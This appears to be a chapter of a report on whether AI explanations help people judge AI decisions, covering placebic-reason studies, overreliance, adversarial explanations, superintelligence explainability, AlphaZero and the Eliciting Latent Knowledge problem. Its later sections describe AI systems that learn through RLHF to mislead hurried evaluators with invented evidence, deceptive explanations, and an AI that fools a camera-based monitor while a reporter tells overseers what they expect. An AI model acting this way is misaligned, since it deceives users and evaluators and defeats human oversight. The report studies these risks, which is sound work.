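A clerk who reads a model's reasons, or a summary of them, still has to decide whether to follow its recommendation. Long before chatbots, psychologists found signs that hearing a reason can sway this kind of decision even when the reason gives no real information.

### Because I have to make copies

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment at a photocopier in a New York graduate school. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

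| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people often agree to a small favour out of habit if they are given a reason, and pay attention to the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

Writers on persuasion have treated this result as important, but each percentage in the table comes from only 15 to 25 people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 5 to 60 points. A partial replication by Valerie Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that the content of the reason mattered. People agreed less often when the experimenter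 said "because I don't want to wait" than when she said she felt really sick. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one usually credited to them.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

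Two of the ten people who saw no explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. All 30 participants had a background in IT. The groups were small, though, and if empty explanations had no effect, the four people who chose the salad in the no-explanation and empty-explanation groups would still all end up in the same group about 9% of the time.

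In other experiments, though, bad explanations made people less inclined to trust or follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust, and bad explanations of a moderately accurate classifier lowered it.

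These results may be compatible. Someone looking at a photograph can see when an explanation has highlighted the wrong part of it, but the explanation "necessary for the algorithm" gives a reader nothing to check. A borrower whose refusal letter cites her "overall credit profile" is in a similar position.

An explanation can also raise trust without making a system seem clearer. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people rated a system with and without an explanation, given as a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised overall trust by a similar amount, but people did not rate the system as more understandable or predictable.

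### Accepting good and bad advice

More trust is useful only if people trust the right outputs. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Many researchers hoped that explanations would reduce it, expecting that a clerk who saw a bad reason would reject the recommendation.

In early studies, people made more accurate decisions when a model explained its advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in all the studies it reviewed, the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people helped by the model 75%. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, even if they don't understand its reasoning.

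Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short written argument. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and on the reviews they could earn a bonus only by being more accurate than the model.

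On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and with highlighted words added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on just showing the model's confidence in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

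Explanations can change who gets the wrong decision without changing a reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from a model, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 8 of the wrong ones, so she still makes 84 correct decisions. The bank would see no difference in her overall accuracy. But she now misses the model's mistakes on four more applicants, and catching such mistakes is the main reason for having her there.

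The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer there made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried adding an argument for the other answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

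Participants in those experiments saw approximations made by LIME or arguments prepared by a person, so the results may have depended on the quality of the explanations. A readable model avoids this problem because its weights are a perfectly faithful explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of facts about each apartment, with two facts in some versions and eight in others. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Every participant saw the same prediction for the same apartment.

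People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow those predictions on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better to copy them than to adjust them.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights were shown the cause of the mistake, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

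Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the weights to notice how odd the apartment was. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it came back for people who had no warning but essentially disappeared for those who saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

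A bank could easily copy both remedies by having the loan officer record her own view before she sees the score and by flagging unusual applications. But the participants in the experiments were members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may learn to read it without being distracted. The experiments also don't count against using readable models for other purposes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its weights.

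### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, and that overreliance is therefore not simply how people respond to explanations. They think most earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. For example, someone who has to read a whole passage to check a written argument about it might as well answer the question herself.

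A rough calculation shows how this works. A reader gains from checking if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is what a wrong output would cost her, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the bank's model is wrong in one case in ten, and each mistake costs the officer 60 minutes of later work. Checking is then worth 6 minutes to her on average. She will not spend 20 minutes reading the whole file, and an explanation that also takes 20 minutes to check changes nothing. If the explanation points to one entry on one bank statement, and she can check it in 2 minutes, it is worth her while.

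Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in the earlier research. In harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, explanations reduced overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also overrelied less when a correct answer paid more.

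This is good evidence that overreliance depends on the situation. But mazes suit explanations unusually well, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A loan officer can check whether the model has an applicant's debts right, but she can't yet check whether the applicant will repay.

The inequality also implies that the officer will check a better model less. If the model is wrong only once in a hundred cases, checking is worth 36 seconds of her time, so even the 2-minute check is no longer worth making. She will catch fewer of the remaining mistakes, although each one harms the applicant as much as before. Her decision depends on her *estimate* of p, so an explanation that merely makes the model sound competent will also lead her to check less.

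Designers can force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in earlier research, such measures led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject those designs.

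### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Language models write explanations that are pleasant to read and sound knowledgeable. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two recent studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. One of the studies suggests that such explanations make mistakes harder to detect. How much harder depends on the reader. For example, technical vocabulary may impress a patient, while a doctor notices that the diagnosis doesn't follow from the explanation.

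Training AI systems on human ratings can unintentionally make them better at persuading people to accept wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared models before and after such training, using programming problems and questions about long texts. Evaluators had only a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

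The trained models defended wrong answers by inventing or cherry-picking evidence and by making consistent arguments for false claims. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Training rewarded the models for winning approval, not for deception, but when evaluators are short of time, a convincing wrong answer earns as much approval as a right one. Evaluators with more time or better tools would catch more of the errors, so the figures apply to hurried readers, who include most people who receive an explanation from a bank or a chatbot.

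In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues asked people how much they believed true and false news headlines, then showed them an AI system's verdict on each headline, sometimes with an explanation. Deliberately deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone did.

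The deceptive explanations may have persuaded people more because a deceptive explainer can make up whatever best fits the conclusion, while an honest one has to work with the evidence there is. But Danry and colleagues also found that people thought an explanation less credible if its reasons didn't logically support the verdict. That protects readers from clumsy lies, but a capable language model can easily make a false reason logically relevant.

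*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) predicted, without experimental evidence, that advanced AI systems could tell people highly believable lies tailored to each listener's abilities and weaknesses. Researchers have since measured part of the skill this would take. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Arguing for a cause is different from explaining one's own decision, and persuasion does not require lies. But a company that wanted applicants to accept its refusals could now use an AI system to argue for each refusal more persuasively than any person it could hire.

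### An explainer with something to gain

Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the usual explanation methods suit developers looking for bugs in their own models, who want the explanation to be true, but fail when the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused an applicant would like the explanation to satisfy her, or at least to give her no grounds for a complaint.

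The argument depends on the bank's freedom to choose among methods, settings and equally accurate models, and therefore among explanations. Each choice is technically defensible, and the applicant sees only the explanation the bank sends. She cannot show that another, equally defensible explanation would have pointed to her postcode.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) tested whether misleading explanations could lead people to trust a model. The researchers built explanations that closely matched an opaque model's outputs but replaced race and gender, which users would object to, with correlated inputs. They showed different explanations to 41 people with expertise in law and criminal justice and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Some explanations led the experts to trust a model that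 they found untrustworthy when they knew which inputs it actually used.

An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can therefore still mislead. In the earlier example, where everyone in postcode 1 has a high income, a bank could claim that a model using only postcode uses only income, and that description would predict every real decision correctly. To show that it is false, someone with access to the model would have to run the model on a high-income person from the other postcode.

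Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind cannot provide the transparency lawmakers want when interests conflict. This seems right for explanations that nobody else checks. The conflict is weaker where the explainer could lose money by giving a false reason, as may be true of an American lender, which has to state its actual reasons and can be sued over them. It also matters who benefits from a good explanation. A consumer group or public advocate that explains a refusal to an applicant gains nothing if she accepts it, although it will usually depend on the bank for access.

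### Would a required explanation expose manipulation?

Suppose a law required the shopping assistant from earlier in this report to explain every recommendation. The owner might disclose the commission for fear of penalties. Or it might let the assistant write whatever explanation sold the most kettles, and shoppers would read a sales pitch where they had previously seen only a product name. A system that had learned to steer people without its owner's knowledge could produce the same pitch unintentionally.

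Researchers could find out which of these happened by running a trial, but not by asking shoppers to rate the explanations. They would take some recommendations already known to be good for the shopper and others known to be good only for the owner, then compare how often people accepted each kind. The figures below are invented to illustrate the two outcomes.

| What shoppers see | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations accepted | Difference |
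|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Explanation that discloses the commission | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Explanation trained to win acceptance | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

If required explanations expose manipulation, the difference should grow. If they are another way to manipulate people, acceptance of both kinds should rise while the difference stays the same or shrinks. Eiband and colleagues recommend including a group that sees empty explanations, which would show how much of any effect comes from the content. The trial would also need explanations from the company's real system, written under its real incentives, because researchers writing their own would have no commission to earn.

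The existing experiments cover parts of such a trial. Danry's results resemble the bottom row, and the beer reviews and logic questions show some of the same pattern without any deception. The harder mazes show that explanations can help people reject bad advice, but the simulated AI wasn't designed to manipulate them. On this evidence, requiring only an explanation probably does more to help a manipulative system mislead individual readers than to prevent it.

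The duty may still be worth having because it gives regulators stated reasons to test, as well as the recommendations themselves. A regulator can collect ten thousand explanations, rerun the system with the commissions removed, and see whether the recommendations change while the stated reasons stay the same. If so, a false explanation would be evidence against the owner, even if it had misled every shopper who read it. This works only if the regulator has access to the system and the staff to test it.

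### Applicants who use what they learn

Companies raise the opposite worry, that applicants will use explanations to manipulate the model. Suppose 900 people apply to a bank during the day and 100 in the early hours, and that 5% of the day applicants and 15% of the night applicants would default. The bank refuses everyone who applies at night, so it makes 900 loans, of which 45 default. Then it starts telling the applicants it refuses the real reason. The night applicants reapply during the day, and the bank can no longer tell them apart from the others. It now makes 1,000 loans, of which 60 default, so its default rate rises from 5% to 6%.

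The applicants changed their scores without becoming any more likely to repay, which people usually call gaming. Someone who cuts her debt payments from 45% of her income to 30% because of a letter has also raised her score, but she has more money left each month. Helping people do this is one of the main purposes of explaining a refusal.

The same input can allow both gaming and improvement. If the applicant moves a debt into her sister's name for a month but keeps paying it, the bank's records show 30% while her budget still shows 45%. So nobody can tell which inputs are safe just by reading the list. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) argues that telling gaming from improvement is a question about causes. The applicant has improved if changing the input also changes the outcome the bank cares about, and has gamed the score if nothing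 else changes. A model trained to find patterns doesn't contain information about which inputs affect that outcome, so the bank needs experiments or outside knowledge to find out.

A bank can look for evidence in its own records by comparing borrowers who reached a score of 80 after receiving a refusal letter with borrowers who had 80 on their first application. If both groups repay equally well, the letters are producing real improvement, or at least doing no damage. If the first group defaults much more often, some of them are probably gaming the score. The comparison is imperfect because people who act on a letter may be more careful with money than those who ignore it, which could hide some gaming.

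Gaming isn't always a reason to withhold explanations, even when it costs the bank money. Of the 100 people who applied at night, 85 would have repaid, but the bank refused them all because of the hour. Many may have worked night shifts. They gained a great deal by applying at noon, while the bank lost a signal that had been unfair to most of the people it affected. Other borrowers may pay slightly more as a result, but the case for secrecy is much weaker than the rise in defaults suggests.

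Secrecy also works unevenly, because people with a broker or a friend in the industry tend to learn what lenders look for anyway. Where applicants might lie about their income, the bank can ask for payslips instead of withholding the explanation. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, since someone who knows exactly which transactions trigger an alert can avoid them and go on stealing. The Dutch regulator's draft makes roughly this distinction by requiring a concrete risk before an organisation shortens its explanation.

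Language models also respond to inputs that applicants can change with almost no effort, such as writing style. The two Gemma 3 models that approved more loans when the application was in formal language would be very easy to game, because any applicant who learned of the preference could have a chatbot rewrite her application in seconds. The bank would lose nothing of value if everyone did this, since writing formally doesn't make anyone better able to repay a loan. Until then, the models would keep denying loans to some applicants because they write plainly.

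## Whether people could understand a superintelligence's reasons

If an AI system approves a loan because the application is written in formal prose, its reason is poor, but anyone can understand it. A much more capable system might decide for reasons that neither the applicant nor the bank's engineers could follow. The extreme case is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, so the evidence comes from theoretical arguments and from narrower programs, such as those for chess and Go, that outplay every human on even terms.

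A superintelligence's reasons might involve ideas that people cannot express. They might be expressible but too long for anyone to read. Or the system might give a false reason even though it could state the true one in one clear sentence. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. For example, a reader with unlimited time could read a very long explanation but would still not know whether it was true.

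### Two claims of impossibility

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. Unexplainability is the claim that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The two definitions are equivalent if "comprehensible" means comprehensible to humans, but he argues for unexplainability from limits on how far an explanation can be shortened, and for incomprehensibility from limits on human memory and intelligence.

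Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing every fact and weight would not help the applicant, so the system names the one or two that mattered most. He calls this explanation inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision could have been different without them.

But the short explanation may be accurate about her refusal. Suppose she needs 80 points, her debts and her short time in the job leave her at 50, and the other 98 facts together can never add more than 10. The bank would have refused her whatever those facts were, so she has the whole reason for the refusal, though not a full description of the model. If the other facts could add 40 points, the same explanation would mislead her. Such a limit may be hard to calculate for a large network, but it is not impossible.

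Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true of strings of any length, and no method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten digits or more. He treats a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string and concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation that keeps everything relevant.

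The theorem covers all possible strings, most of which are random noise. A trained model works only because the cases it handles have patterns, so it is not a typical string, and the theorem doesn't show that any real decision is incompressible. The theorem also concerns shortening a string so that the reader can rebuild the original exactly, which an explanation for refusing a loan doesn't need to allow. Yampolskiy accepts that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then no longer make the best decisions. For loans, the loss in accuracy may be small, since readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on that kind of data.

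Yampolskiy's most ambitious argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about whole numbers, if it is strong enough to cover ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. He matches decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions are unexplainable. He grants that this matching does not preserve what the decisions are about. It also does not fit the applicant's question. Anyone with the program and her application could prove that the program refuses her by running it and writing down every step, although the record would be far too long to read. Gödel's unprovable statements cannot be proved this way.

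The argument applies better to proofs that a decision was *right*, which Yampolskiy regards as the ideal explanation. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. Few decisions outside games and mathematics can be proved right in this way, whether a person or an AI makes them, just as a loan officer can't prove that a borrower will default.

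Yampolskiy also compares people to simple computing machines. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth, but a machine with unlimited memory can. Yampolskiy thinks people would be like the limited machine, because they hold about seven items in short-term memory and a superintelligence might hold a trillion. But he adds that this is only true in practice, and that people could keep up if they had infinite time. People can also work through problems that exceed their short-term memory by writing things down. The comparison therefore suggests that some explanations may be too long for people to follow in the time they have, but it does not show that some ideas are beyond human expression.

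The comparison with children is more persuasive. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, a parent may say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would give adults answers like these, because the gap in intelligence would be at least as large. That may be so, but a child can correctly work out from the first answer that a baby has two parents, whereas the stork story would mislead the child. Even if people could never follow a superintelligence's full reasons, it would matter a great deal whether the simplified version was roughly true or made up.

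The reasons people give for their own decisions aren't 100% accurate, and Yampolskiy concludes that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable. If that is right, his standard of 100% accuracy doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from a family doctor, whose patients manage with incomplete reasons. It is better to judge, as Jacovi and Goldberg do, whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

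### An hour's reading

A rough calculation shows how much would have to be left out. The figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

Suppose someone is willing to spend an hour on an explanation. At 250 words a minute she reads 15,000 words. English is predictable enough that six bits a word is a reasonable allowance (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so she takes in about 90,000 bits. Suppose the system has a trillion weights and stores each in eight bits, which makes 8 trillion bits. Then

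8,000,000,000,000 / 90,000 ≈ 89 million hours,

or about 30,000 years of reading for eight hours a day. If someone found a way to compress the weights a hundredfold, it would still take 300 years.

Nobody could read a complete account of a superintelligent system, and changing the format would not help. Yampolskiy notes that engineers can in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements, but people could read the tree and still not understand it. Today's large language models are already far too big to read in full, so this problem doesn't depend on superintelligence.

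A reason for one decision can be tiny by comparison. "The bank would have lent to you if debt payments had taken 30% of your income instead of 45%" is 19 words, or a little over 100 bits. The sentence leaves out nearly everything about the model, but if it is true, the applicant can still use it.

An explanation can be short only if the reader already has the concepts it uses. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave preeclampsia as its reason for asking about a pregnant woman's eyesight, that word was enough for a doctor, but the patient might have needed several paragraphs. A superintelligence that relied on a concept nobody else had would have to teach people that concept before it could explain its reasons.

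Some decisions may also have no short reason. A bank might score applicants on 10,000 facts, each of which adds or subtracts a hundredth of a point. An applicant who fell 30 points short would gain only a fifth of a point by reversing ten unfavourable facts. The bank could truthfully tell her that many small things counted against her, but that would not help her much. However large the system is, she could still get short answers to narrow questions, such as a yes or no on whether a different postcode would have changed the outcome.

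### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his case is that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. A superintelligence would be faster and have more memory, but people could make up the difference with time and tools.

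The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk with enough paper could perform every multiplication in the bank's neural network and still have no idea why it refused the loan. The argument therefore also requires that people can come to understand any subject. The history of science makes this plausible, but nobody has proved it. Even if Deutsch is right, reaching that understanding would take too long for a borrower who has a month to appeal.

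Chess offers a way to test whether experts can learn ideas that a machine discovered. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that the program had and people lacked:

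1. They collected positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network that set the chosen line apart.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the pupil, on positions that showed the same pattern. They kept the pattern if the pupil then played better in other positions of that kind.
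4. They discarded patterns that they could reconstruct as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's.

In the second step, a concept is a list of numbers v that solves

min ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers in one layer of the network at move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the chosen line to contain at least as much of it throughout. (For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed.) Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries in v, keeps the concept simple.

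The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to their rule for choosing the pupil, which had to be a version that agreed with AlphaZero's best move less than 20% of the time, so it does not mean that 97.6% were unteachable. The fourth step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without a verbal explanation of the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

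| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it straight away. The advanced pawn weakened the enemy king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces, which justified a detour that seems to waste a move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

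Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because results this spread out can't give one much below 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce.

The cause is harder to establish, because the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They had checked for something similar with the AI pupil by also training it on random positions. The human study had no equivalent check, such as a group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts.

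*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a lesson that failed. The concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different one afterwards. The researchers suspect that human players put more weight on principles such as getting the king to safety early, and that this concept needed more examples.

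The study is good evidence that people can learn some things that only a machine had learned before. It can't show how much of what AlphaZero learned people could learn too, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts. The grandmasters also learned to play more like AlphaZero without being given its reasons in words. Schut and colleagues admit that they have trouble naming the concepts without oversimplifying them, and suggest that a new concept might need a new word.

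Go players have spent ten years in a much larger version of this experiment. Shin, Kim and van Opheusden (2023) found that human play may have improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players tried moves nobody had made before. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied what professionals learned from the programs and found changes in their standard patterns of play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes a commentator who thought that winning even with three stones would have been difficult without a decade of training with AI.

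The players still can't say why many of the programs' moves are good. According to Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* ("Professionals' study groups fade as players learn from an 'AI teacher'"), people can interpret some of the moves, but many remain hard to understand exactly. One leading professional told Michelle Kim, for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), that learning from AI meant developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. A gut feeling is enough to win games, but it can't justify a borrower's appeal or a regulator's ruling.

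Mathematicians have done better at putting a machine's ideas into words. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay in favour of funding mathematics, Park (2026) stresses that they had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before others in the field could absorb it. The model had used algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that experts already knew but had not successfully applied to this problem. Park also describes a small network that learned a method for doing arithmetic on a circle, like adding hours on a clock. Researchers could decode the method only because they recognised the mathematics, known as Fourier analysis.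 Whether people can understand a machine's reasons therefore depends partly on who examines them.

### Perfect moves without principles

Chess also contains the clearest examples of correct decisions that experts can't explain. An endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left. A computer builds it by starting from the checkmates and working backwards, recording the outcome of each position with perfect play. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They provide a complete and accurate justification for every move, for example that it wins in 40 moves while every other move only draws.

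In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook when a computer defended using a precomputed table of best moves. Chess books treated this as a routine win, and perfect play from his position took 31 moves. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and just managed it. People still understand almost nothing of some other endings, even after study. One win with a rook and knight against two knights takes 262 moves, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster understood its moves no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

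A chess endgame table stores only results, so it contains no principle, and for the longest endings there may be none to find. A superintelligence might then play them perfectly by calculation and have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. Deutsch could correctly reply that people understand why the moves win, since they know how the computer built the table, but that knowledge would not help Browne choose his next move.

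The AlphaZero concepts and the long endings are both unusual cases. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that another program could learn, and writers remember the longest endings because they are strange. Many simple endings follow rules that beginners learn in an afternoon.

Lending is probably closer to the simple endings. Whether a borrower repays depends heavily on illnesses, divorces and job losses that no system can foresee from an application form, which limits how much even a superintelligence could improve on a good scorecard. So there will often be a short reason that is nearly right. Long plans in complicated settings, such as running a power grid during an attack, leave much more room for steps that work for reasons no person could grasp.

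### A diamond and a camera

Even if a true reason exists and is short enough to understand, people still have to get the system to state it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, explains why ordinary training might not achieve this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would still look perfect.

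To predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The owner only needs a true answer to "Is the diamond still there?" and does not have to understand how the theft worked. In a discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra wrote that the researchers hoped to solve the problem even for methods of theft that humans could not understand.

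The obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. They describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
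- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers. Training compares the reporter's answers with people's, so both score equally well. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the owner has no training answers for those cases because she would get them wrong herself.

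Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong because the video is misleading. A perfect direct translator matches 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000, so training favours the simulator.

The same thing could happen to explanations. A bank might reward its system for giving reasons that loan officers accept. The system would then earn the reward by giving the true reason when the officers can check it, and otherwise the reason they would have expected, such as the applicant's debts. It may therefore pass every test the officers know how to set.

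Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 may be a small example of this. The model probably learned to give that explanation by imitating human ones, not by being rewarded for convincing ones, but a human simulator would have given the same answer.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the system has already worked out what is happening, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they worry that nobody knows whether training would produce this reporter or the human simulator. A language model has also learned from enormous amounts of text what people tend to believe, so simulating a person may take little extra effort.

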